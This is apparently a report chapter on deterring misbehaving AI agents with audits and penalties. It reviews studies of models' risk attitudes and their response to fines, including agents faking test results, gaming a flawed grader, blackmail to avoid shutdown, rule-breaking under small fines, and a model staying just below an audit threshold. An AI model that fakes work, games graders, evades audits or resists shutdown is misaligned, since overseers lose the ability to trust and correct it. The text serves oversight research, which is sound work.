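To see how attitudes to risk have changed, Mikaelson and colleagues ran the token test on 15 OpenAI models from five generations, with up to three sizes per generation. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 thus behaved almost exactly like the CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.05, and GPT-5.6 like a risk-neutral one. The smaller models changed less steadily. One line of them went from 7.23 to 10.02 in a single generation, and another fell from 8.97 to 7.06 before rising again. By GPT-5.6, all sizes were within half a token of risk neutrality.

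Newer models also answered more consistently. Older models changed their choices when the researchers reordered the options or asked for an answer without any reasoning. The older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts at once or explained their thinking first, both of which make the gamble's average payoff easier to calculate. This suggested that newer models look risk-neutral and consistent because they calculate the average payoff and choose whichever option is higher.

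The researchers checked this by comparing an older and a newer model from each of seven families, on token choices and on realistic stories about topics such as medicine, investment and computing power. Other language models classified the written explanations for 13,538 choices of the option with the lower average. Most of the older models had calculated the averages correctly but chose the lower one because of the story. Newer models were more likely to choose according to the average. Among choices of the option with the higher average, the share of explanations that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. An explanation may not reveal how a model reached its choice, but the choices themselves changed in the same direction in every family except GLM.

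A risk-neutral agent is easy to plan for, so an overseer could welcome this trend. But a model that follows a rule in textbook gambles may not follow it when nobody has stated the odds.

### Caution that grows with the stakes

Mikaelson and colleagues gave the four frontier models dollar gambles, each with an even chance of paying 50% more or 50% less than its average. The models' caution grew substantially over these gambles. The table shows roughly how much of the average each model gave up to avoid the gamble, out of a maximum of 50%.

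| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. The researchers suggest that the larger models may be reproducing a pattern from human experiments in their training data, or that safety training may have taught them to be more careful when stakes are higher.

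These figures also show that no single CARA coefficient describes such a model. Giving up 5% of a $10 gamble implies a coefficient of about 0.04 per dollar for Opus 5, while giving up 15% of a $10 million gamble implies about 0.00000013, some 300,000 times smaller. An overseer who measured Opus 5 on the small gamble and used the result in the deterrence condition for the large one would expect far more caution than the model showed. The overseer therefore has to measure the attitude on gambles of about the same size as the scheme's gains and penalties.

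### Who benefits, and what the tokens buy

The researchers ran another version of the token test on nine models, telling each that the winnings would go to the model itself, to a person or to another AI. Five of the nine distinguished between these beneficiaries:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
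| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

All five were most cautious on behalf of a person. Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no meaningful difference. Which column matters to an overseer depends on who gains from the misbehaviour. An agent that fakes a test to please its user may treat the gamble as the user's, while one that fakes it to gain computing time for itself may be less cautious.

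Mikaelson and colleagues then attached consequences to the tokens. For an AI beneficiary, the total would decide either how many extra processor cores it received or how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the sure amount. When Opus 5 was choosing for itself, its certainty equivalent fell by 0.5 tokens with cores at stake and by 1.1 tokens with steering at stake. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react to any of the consequences.

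Part of this apparent caution may not reflect the models' attitude to risk. The prompts did not say how many cores a token would buy, so a model could reasonably assume that the first few cores would be more useful than later ones. It would then prefer the sure amount for the same reason as Alice, who needed exactly $50 for her bus ticket. Many of the shifts were also smaller than one step of the test.

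### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 does not fit the trend towards steady risk neutrality. The researchers gave it and three other models 37 rewordings of the basic prompt and 31 versions with an extra sentence, such as a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. Opus 5's varied by about 0.9 tokens across the rewordings, even after the researchers excluded the most variable fifth, and by 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately. Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although one sentence in the paper calls it the most stable. Higher numbers in the paper's figures mean larger changes.

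Opus 5 was also strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 realistic stories, whereas most of the other models stayed close to neutral in nearly all of them. The effect was largest in a story about autonomy, where an AI system could either make a fixed share of its decisions without human review or take a gamble that would set the share at 80% or 10% with equal probability. In one answer, Opus 5 chose a sure 14% over the gamble, which averaged 45%, explaining that review catches its errors and that it does not value independence for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a sure 34% because the gamble's average was higher.

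If the explanation is accurate, Opus 5 puts little value on the extra autonomy and so has little to gain from the gamble. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute its answer purely to dislike of risk. An overseer may learn more from the comparison about what each model values than about its attitude to risk, and the deterrence condition depends on both.

In stories with a clear threshold, where a bad outcome would close a bridge or lead to a bank being seized, models that avoided the gamble did so under every rewording. Their caution was much less stable when a bad outcome was just a lower number. A penalty with a definite and irreversible consequence may therefore have a more predictable effect than a deduction of points, although the researchers had only three matched cases of each kind and did not test penalties.

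Opus 5.5 gave no usable measurement because it refused too many of the questions. It refused every choice about its own tokens, 69% of the choices on behalf of a person, and up to 33% of the gambles with no story. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 questions. Some of Mikaelson and colleagues' results suggest that the wording caused the refusals, although they describe the refusals as a sign of extreme risk aversion. In the autonomy story, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. A dislike of risk should not depend on the order of the options. An overseer who gets a refusal learns nothing about how the model weighs a gamble, and should treat its attitude to risk as unknown.

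### Reading the attitude from inside the model

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used a method that needs no repeated questions when a model's internals are public. A language model gives every possible next word, or part of a word, a numerical score and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers asked the model to choose between two investment portfolios, A and B, and recorded its scores for the two letters. The gap between the scores shows how strongly the model prefers one portfolio, while a single answer shows only which one it picked. For five proprietary models, whose scores they could not fully observe, they sampled answers repeatedly.

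They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is its expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies), and β is the attitude to risk. All 12 models had a positive β, meaning risk aversion, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. To see what this means, take a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. To accept a standard deviation of 20% instead, Qwen3-8B would need an expected return of about 6.0%, and Ministral about 9.1%.

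The models always favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But when the options labelled A and B were identical, nine of the 12 models put more than 95% of the probability on one letter. Among the seven models with public internals, the position of the options decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was better on both counts, but 42% of those in which the two were about equally attractive. This bias is a problem for any test that looks for a certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount an agent finds as attractive as a gamble. Buchanan and Foster corrected for it by presenting every pair in both orders.

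Swapping the order does not remove the effect of wording. When the researchers replaced their full sentences with a compact table, Llama 3.1 8B went from clearly risk-averse to nearly neutral. Its β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, and the return it needed for the riskier portfolio fell from about 8.1% to 5.0%.

### Fitting whole utility curves

A price list measures an agent's attitude to risk at a single gamble. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tried to recover the whole utility curve. They gave six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters thousands of randomly generated pairs of lotteries and fitted ten families of curves, including CARA, to the models' choices. They then tested how well the best curve predicted held-out choices.

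The curve predicted 94% of the choices of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, but only 60% of those of a model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would get about 50%. The authors warn that a curve reveals little about a model unless it predicts the model's choices well. The same applies to the CARA coefficients used here. An overseer can always calculate a coefficient from a switching point, but it is only useful if it also predicts the agent's answers to other gambles.

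Wang and colleagues also gave the six models a standard 13-question survey that financial planners use to assess clients. All six scored "average", although their lottery choices fitted different curves. This kind of survey is therefore too coarse to set an audit rate.

### Where the three studies agree and differ

None of the three studies found that risk seeking was the norm. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, eight of the nine models were slightly or clearly risk-averse on average across 21 conditions, and the ninth, Qwen3-8B, was indistinguishable from neutral on the few conditions that gave a usable result. The other two studies both tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their results also agree. Wang and colleagues estimated an aversion strong enough that the model would swap an even chance of $100 or $200 for a sure $123. But many of their best-fitting curves did not bend downwards throughout,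 so a model may avoid some gambles and seek out others.

The studies differ most on how strong the risk aversion is. Much of this difference probably comes from the models and the answer format. Buchanan and Foster tested small or older models and made them answer with a single letter, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer models that could reason before answering. Reasoning does not explain the whole difference, because when Buchanan and Foster let four of their models reason, two became less risk-averse and two became more so.

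Qwen3-8B's measured attitude to risk depended heavily on the test. It was mildly risk-averse in the portfolio test and risk-neutral in the token test. In Mikaelson and colleagues' bare dollar gambles with the widest spread, it took the sure amount every time, however small. An overseer who used only one of these tests would not have seen this variation.

### Why the attitude may not carry over to misbehaviour

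All these tests use hypothetical prizes. Holt and Laury found that multiplying the prizes by 20 or more made people much more cautious when the experimenters paid in cash, but made little difference when the prizes were imaginary. Models' answers change with the size of imaginary prizes, which suggests that they are not simply behaving as people do in such tests. These tests don't show whether a model's answers would change again if it expected to receive the prize.

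Another problem is that Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances, and their token gambles involved only gains. In the running example, faking the test has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 40. Suppose a model treats even odds correctly but acts as if a 20% chance of being caught were 10%. It would look risk-neutral in the token test, but it would value faking at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, and so it would fake. Prospect theory describes distortions of this kind in people, so an overseer should test gambles with the same odds and the same mixture of gains and losses as the audit scheme.

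Models may also recognise that they are taking a test. Telling a model that it is "playing a choice game" makes this obvious. Some of the 31 extra sentences identified the question as part of a safety evaluation or a study of risk preferences, and the 31 as a group barely affected three of the four models. This is only mildly reassuring, because the original prompt already looked like a test. A model could calculate the average and choose accordingly to appear predictable, then behave differently in ordinary work.

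Measuring how a model gambles with tokens, even perfectly, would not show how much it values what it could gain from misbehaving. The deterrence condition depends on the utility of the outside gain and of the penalty, and neither is in tokens. A model can be risk-neutral about tokens and still care so much about finishing a task that no penalty the overseer can impose would deter it from misbehaving to do so. It may also have learned never to fake results, in which case its attitude to risk is irrelevant.

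Mikaelson and colleagues say that their results may not predict behaviour in agentic work, and cite evidence that the preferences models state are only weakly related to what they do as agents. They leave to future research whether a model's risk profile predicts rule-breaking. Friesen found a link between the two in people, so one is plausible in models, but testing for it would mean giving models real opportunities to misbehave.

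### A range of attitudes to design for

Given these limits, an overseer should use measurements to set a range of attitudes that the audit scheme must work for. The running example shows how to do this, assuming one token counts as one unit of payoff and the CARA formula holds over that range.

The highest certainty equivalent measured in the test of beneficiaries was Llama 4 Maverick's, at 10.44 tokens. Because the test used one-token steps, the true value could be as high as about 11, which corresponds to a risk-seeker with a coefficient of 0.02. With a fine of 40, deterring that agent requires a catch probability of 29%, compared with 20% for a risk-neutral agent. The overseer should also allow for the effects of wording and layout, which were at most about 1.5 tokens in the four models that faced the full set of rewordings. Adding this raises the certainty equivalent to about 12.5, close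 to that of the risk-seeker with a coefficient of 0.05, and raises the necessary catch probability to 43%.

Better measurement can shrink this margin. If tests with finer steps, larger gambles and more varied prompts all put the certainty equivalent between 9.8 and 10.2, the necessary catch probability lies between 18% and 22%, and the overseer needs about half as much auditing. This reduction depends on the agent treating misbehaviour as it treats the test gambles, so the overseer should keep a wider margin where a missed fake would do serious harm. The overseer should also update the range whenever the developer releases a new version or trains the model further, since training can change its attitude to risk.

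The cautious end of the range matters because false alarms can put cautious agents off honest work. Kimi K3's reading of 7.76 on behalf of a person corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.046, close to the risk-averse agent's 0.05. An overseer who sets the audit rate for the most risk-seeking agent in the range therefore has to check that the most cautious one will still take the job.

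## Testing whether AI agents respond to audits and penalties

Knowing an agent's attitude to risk helps an overseer only if the agent reacts to audits and penalties. Researchers have tested this by building fines into training rewards and by describing audits and penalties in the agent's instructions.

### What training does with equal averages

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its average reward. Suppose the coding agent fakes the test with probability f and otherwise works honestly for 0. Its average reward is

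J = f × [(1 − p) × 10 − p × F].

The training algorithm estimates how J changes as f changes. That rate of change is the part in square brackets, which is the average payoff from faking. The catch probability p and the fine F matter only through this average. It is −2 both when p = 0.2 and F = 50 (8 − 10) and when p = 0.02 and F = 590 (9.8 − 11.8), so both schemes should push the model away from faking equally hard. The formula contains no utility curve, so this kind of training is risk-neutral.

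This is true only of the exact average, which the algorithm has to estimate from a limited number of attempts. The payoff from faking has a standard deviation of 24 with the frequent fine and 84 with the rare one, so the algorithm needs about 12 times as many fakes to estimate the average equally well with the rare fine. In a sample of eight fakes, the chance that the overseer catches none is 17% with the frequent fine and 85% with the rare one. When it catches none, the average payoff from faking appears to be 10. Some training code also caps extreme rewards. Capping fines at 50 would leave the frequent fine unchanged but cut the rare one from 590 to 50, which would raise the average payoff from faking under the rare fine to 8.8.

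### Frequent mild audits against rare severe ones

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared frequent and rare fines in real training runs. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write answers that score well with a flawed automatic grader, and used the average score from two stronger graders as their measure of true quality. Misbehaviour here means earning a higher score than the answer's quality justifies. For example, the flawed grader rewarded confident detail but could not check facts. After training without audits, the model invented details in 97% of answers to questions about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, up from 83% before training.

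The researchers audited each answer with probability p. An unaudited answer kept the flawed grader's score. An audited answer received the true-quality score instead, minus a fine of F for each unit by which its unearned score exceeded a tolerance. They varied p but kept p × F at 1, so the expected fine for a given answer was always the same. Two other models compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers from before this training. The win rate is how often they preferred the answer from after training.

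| Scheme | Audit rate | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | – | 66.6% |
| True-quality score but no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| True-quality score for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |

Across the three schemes with the same expected fine, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits with large fines barely improved the win rate compared with no audits. They did have some effect on the behaviour they penalised, cutting the share of the score gain that quality did not justify from 41% to 20%.

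### A risk attitude or a noisy signal?

In Becker's theory, an offender who responds more to certainty than to severity likes risk. The same pattern in this model doesn't show that it likes risk, because the training algorithm raises average reward. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of the result to noise. Each training step used 512 answers, and the tolerance was set so that about 10% of answers exceeded it before training. At an audit rate of 2%, the first steps would each contain about one fined answer, compared with ten at 20%. When audits were rare, the few fines were so large that they dominated the updates to the model.

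The schemes also differed in their average rewards, even though their expected fines matched. An audited answer lost its unearned score as well as paying any fine, and audits were ten times as frequent at 20% as at 2%. Even a perfect maximiser of average reward would therefore have had more reason to behave well under frequent audits. The researchers checked this with the scheme that had no fine, which raised the win rate by only 1.4 points, and concluded that deterrence explains most of the effect. But they ran this check only at an audit rate of 5%. If the effect of losing the score grows in proportion to the audit rate, it would account for about 5 points between 2% and 20%, more than the entire 4.2-point difference, but less than 1 point of the 3.7-point rise between 2% and 5%. Three training runs per scheme are too few to determine how much each explanation contributes.

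Larger training batches would help to separate noise from a taste for risk, since they reduce noise but would not remove a preference for gambles. Some evidence already suggests that large penalties can make learning harder. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained the same size of Qwen3 model on logic puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for every wrong answer, so getting caught was not a matter of chance. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether and so earned 0. But the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20, so training with the larger penalty had failed to find a better strategy that was available.

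Whichever explanation is right, many small penalties are a safer choice than a few enormous ones for an overseer who trains a model. The evidence comes from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

Wang, Du and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever the flawed grader scored it much higher than a second grader did. They set the threshold to audit 5% of the model's original answers, but the graders disagreed more as training went on, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. Once the extra audits were accounted for, targeted audits worked about as well as random ones. Slightly more answers than expected also fell just below the threshold, much as taxpayers' incomes cluster just below the point where a higher tax rate starts. The excess was 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under random audits, but the confidence interval for the difference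 included zero. This is at most an early sign that a model can learn to stay just inside a rule it can predict.

### Telling a model how likely an audit is

Most overseers use models trained by someone else, so they can only describe the audit in the instructions. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether such a description changes behaviour in a scenario where earlier research had found that models sometimes blackmail a decision-maker who is about to shut them down. The researchers told Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 that the probability of an audit was 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. As the stated probability rose, the rate of harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. The models also wrote more about the probability in their reasoning as it increased.

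The experiment shows that stated audits can change what a model does when the misbehaviour is serious and the model has something to gain from it. It is less clear that the models were weighing up a gamble. In another condition, where the researchers told the models that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation, Opus 4's behaviour barely changed and R1's harmful acts fell somewhat, but Sonnet 4's fell to about the level seen under high-probability monitoring. For Sonnet 4, a high audit probability may have worked mainly by suggesting that somebody was watching. An overseer relying on that effect can't assume that results from the deterrence condition predict how the model would respond to a different audit rate or penalty.

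### When a fine becomes a price

Adding a penalty to a rule can also make behaviour worse. The best-known example in people comes from a study of day-care centres that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000. When the centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt a duty to be on time, and the fine led them to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

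In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 models, most with publicly available weights. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down, and had to choose one of five suppliers of printer toner. A state regulation called for a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier with the certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so obeying the regulation cost the company an extra $2,400.

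The researchers varied how they worded the rule and what they said about enforcement. The small fine was $2,400, with an audit "unlikely but possible". The medium fine was $4,800, with an audit "possible", and the large fine was $7,200, with an audit "likely". In their analysis, the researchers assumed these words meant probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, which would make the expected fines $480, $2,400 and $5,760. A risk-neutral company would then break the rule under the small fine, be indifferent under the medium one and obey under the large one.

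When the rule was phrased as a command and the prompt mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models always chose a certified supplier. Adding the small fine lowered compliance in seven models and left the other five at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell furthest, from 100% to 34%, and returned to 100% under the large fine. The effect was often larger when the prompt only stated that a regulation existed. The table shows five models that complied less under the small fine with this neutral wording.

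| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |

Each figure comes from at most 25 answers, so differences of about 10 points mean little, but the largest drops are far too big to be due to chance.

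Okamoto and colleagues conclude that stating a penalty turns a prohibition into a calculation of costs and benefits. The results also fit a simpler explanation. Models given the small fine were also told that an audit was unlikely, and models without that information may have assumed stricter enforcement. The deterrence condition would then predict lower compliance under the small fine. When the prompt added that another company had been fined, compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini, which also fits this explanation because the stated penalty was unchanged. Parents at the day-care centres might likewise have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them.

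A prompt that stated the fine but not the odds of an audit would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also cannot show the models' attitude to risk, because the fine and the odds of an audit always rose together and the company, not the model, would pay.

In either case, an overseer should be wary of announcing a weak penalty. In this study, a plain instruction to obey all laws, regardless of what a user asked, often worked better. The researchers tested it on models under pressure from employees, who mentioned deadlines, budgets or their own authority. The instruction raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok but only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash, averaged over nine kinds of pressure with no fine or a small one. It was least reliable against deadlines. A claim of urgency, combined with the neutral wording and the small fine, cut compliance to 9% or less in every model, and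 adding the instruction fully restored it only in Qwen 3.5 Flash.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Question-answering tests show more clearly whether models act on stated payoffs, because the best response is easy to calculate. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and told them the score for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 8 and a refusal scores 0, then to get the highest average score a model should answer only when its confidence is above 8/9, or about 89%.

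In the most revealing condition, a correct answer earned nothing, a wrong answer lost a point, and a refusal scored 0. Answering could lose points but never gain them, so no attitude to risk can justify a guess. Yet on difficult science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When offered the same payoffs as a bet with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

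The models could therefore reason about a bet but often failed to do so while working on another task. Asking for the answer, the confidence in it and the final decision in three separate prompts helped a lot. On the science questions, with a penalty of 8, this raised the average score of six models from −3.5 to −1.3, which is still below the 0 they would have earned by refusing every question. The six were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, all now old. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did much better with separate prompts.

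Later experiments found the same problem in newer models. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 100 for a wrong one, a model that is right nine times in ten averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, while one that always declines scores 0. Penalties stated in the prompt hardly changed behaviour, but penalties that the same researchers applied in training changed it sharply.

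The most recent results are more mixed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which the prompt set a reward for declining to answer. Four frontier models declined more often as the reward rose, as they should, but at the two highest rewards they would still have scored better by never answering. Moon's own experiments covered 12 versions of four smaller open models. When declining earned 0.75 and a correct answer earned 1, the models declined 20% of the time. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the reward for declining from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points. No attitude to risk can explain that drop, because a larger sure reward is better for every agent.

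Moon's results show how a test of audits could mislead researchers. The extra line raised the rate of declining from 4% to 54% even when the prompt set no scoring rule. A researcher who had added the line and a penalty together, and compared the result with an ordinary prompt, could easily have credited the increase to the penalty.

Models respond to audit rules much more reliably when they are given the expected payoffs than when they have to calculate them. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five recent Qwen and DeepSeek models to choose between truthful and misleading reports of what had influenced their answers. Hiding an influence had the highest expected payoff under one audit rule, and honesty did under another. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, the models switched reports almost every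 time the rule changed. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they were much less likely to choose the truthful report where it had the highest expected payoff.

Other stated incentives also have weak effects. Belotti and colleagues' offers of money for correct answers made no detectable difference, as described earlier. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared AI agents with people in a game where players contribute tokens to a group and can punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' by 0.25 to 2.32. The agents tended to punish the most generous players, so this result may reflect who was punished more than how agents respond to punishment.

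Whether a model is acting for itself or playing a part also matters. In *Law in Silico* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B simulated people in several countries, and the simulated crime rates fell as punishments became more severe. This shows that the model has learned how people are supposed to respond to punishment, but it may not respond that way itself.

### What the agent wants

An incentive works only if the agent cares about what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose the coding agent is risk-neutral and fully values the 10 it gains from faking, but cares only a quarter as much about the points it loses when caught. A fine of 40 then matters to it only as much as a loss of 10, and the catch probability needed to deter it rises from 20% to 50%. If it does not care about points at all, no fine in points will deter it. An overseer who saw no response to a fine could easily blame the agent's attitude to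 risk when the agent just cared too little about points.

Some models do seem to respond to one kind of reward, the approval of whatever scores their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model aiming for a high score behaves identically to one aiming to do what they intend.

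To test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers made two copies of it and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used documents because models often recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and choose whatever they think the tester wants to see.

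The models were unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users and developers on neutral choices of coding style. In a separate test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86 points in response to the grader's preferences, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

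These results suggest that a penalty in the grader's score could strongly affect a heavily trained model if the model believes the penalty is real. This would also explain why the same penalty can fail when a prompt merely mentions it. But a model that behaves well only for its score has no reason to do so when it thinks nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues point out that some models may seek a high score for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals. A penalty would stop working on such a model once the grader could no longer affect that purpose.

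Threatening harm to others does not seem to be a good substitute. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested models that were told their misbehaviour would get engineers laid off or other AI agents shut down. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but their rate of harmful behaviour did not change consistently.

### A test protocol

An overseer who wants to know whether a particular agent responds to audits can avoid most of these problems with a fairly simple experiment:

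1. **Give the agent a real opportunity to misbehave** in a task like its normal work, inside a sealed test environment. In the running example, this would be a program that is hard to fix and a test result that is easy to fake. Nothing in the prompt should describe the task as a game or an evaluation.
2. **Include a group of runs with no penalty** and no mention of audits. This shows how often the agent misbehaves when nothing deters it. If it never does, the experiment can only reveal whether a penalty makes things worse.
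3. **Include a plain instruction**, such as "Do not fake test results", with no audit or penalty. If this works as well as the penalty, the overseer has no evidence that the penalty adds anything.
4. **Include a mention of audits without numbers.** In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the researchers note that stating a penalty for wrong answers also draws attention to the option of declining, so the two effects mix. Mentioning an audit may likewise remind an agent that faking is wrong.
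5. **Vary the catch probability and the fine separately**, and keep every other word the same. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) used a similar design for wrong answers, with three sizes of penalty and three styles of instruction.
6. **Use a currency the agent might value**, and repeat the experiment with another if the first has no effect.

For the fifth step, three catch probabilities and three fines are enough to distinguish the agents in the running example. The table shows which agents the deterrence condition predicts will work honestly, assuming the gain from faking is 10 and the risk-averse and risk-seeking agents have CARA coefficients of 0.05 and −0.05.

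| Fine | Catch probability 0.1 | Catch probability 0.3 | Catch probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | Risk-averse | Risk-averse, risk-neutral |
| 40 | Risk-averse | Risk-averse, risk-neutral | All three |
| 100 | Risk-averse, risk-neutral | Risk-averse, risk-neutral | All three |

An agent that ignores audits will fake equally often in all nine cells and in the runs with no penalty. An agent that reacts only to the mention of an audit will fake less often in the nine cells than in the runs with no penalty, but its rate will be the same in all nine. If faking becomes more common as the fine or the catch probability rises, no attitude to risk can explain it, and the overseer should look for a problem with the wording or with the agent's understanding of the rules.

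An overseer needs about 290 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a faking rate of 30% from one of 20% at the usual 5% significance level. With 25 runs per group, the experiment will reliably detect only very large effects, such as Gemini 3 Flash's fall from 100% to 34%.

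## Paying in chances of a fixed prize

If an agent responds to rewards but its attitude to risk is uncertain, the overseer can make that attitude irrelevant by using a binary lottery payment. Better work raises the agent's chance of winning one fixed prize, instead of earning it a larger sum. The prize might be an hour of computing time, with each point the agent earns adding one percentage point to its chance of winning. Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, credit the idea to C. A. Smith, who proposed it in 1961, and to Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, who arrived at it independently and used it in 1979.

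The proof takes two lines. If P is the agent's overall chance of the prize, its expected utility is

P × u(prize) + (1 − P) × u(nothing)
= u(nothing) + P × [u(prize) − u(nothing)].

The bracket is positive for every agent that prefers the prize to nothing, so the agent does best by making P as large as possible. The bends in its utility curve no longer matter, because the payment uses only two points on the curve. With only two possible outcomes, the option with the higher chance of the better one stochastically dominates the other.

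The result depends on two assumptions. The first, which is hardly controversial, is that the agent prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. The second is that it treats a chance of a chance as a single chance, so that an 80% chance of getting a 60% chance of the prize is as good as a 48% chance of the prize. Economists call this the reduction of compound lotteries. Every expected-utility maximiser satisfies both assumptions, and so does Buchak's Bob, as long as he applies his weighting to the overall chance.

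### The running example in chances

Suppose that honest work gives the coding agent 50 points, and therefore a 50% chance of the prize. An undetected fake looks like better work and adds 10 points. If the overseer catches the fake, the agent loses all its points. Faking then wins the prize with probability

(1 − p) × 0.6 + p × 0 = 0.6 × (1 − p),

which is below 0.5 whenever the catch probability p is above one in six. At the 0.2 of the running example, faking wins 48% of the time and honest work 50%, so every agent that wants the prize works honestly, whatever its attitude to risk.

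With a gain of 10 and a fine of 50 in money, the deterrence condition requires a catch probability of 3% for the risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.05, 17% for the risk-neutral agent and 41% for the risk-seeking agent. Paying in chances of the prize instead brings all three to 17%. This greatly reduces the auditing needed if the agent is risk-seeking, but increases it if the agent is risk-averse, because its fear of a large fine no longer adds to deterrence.

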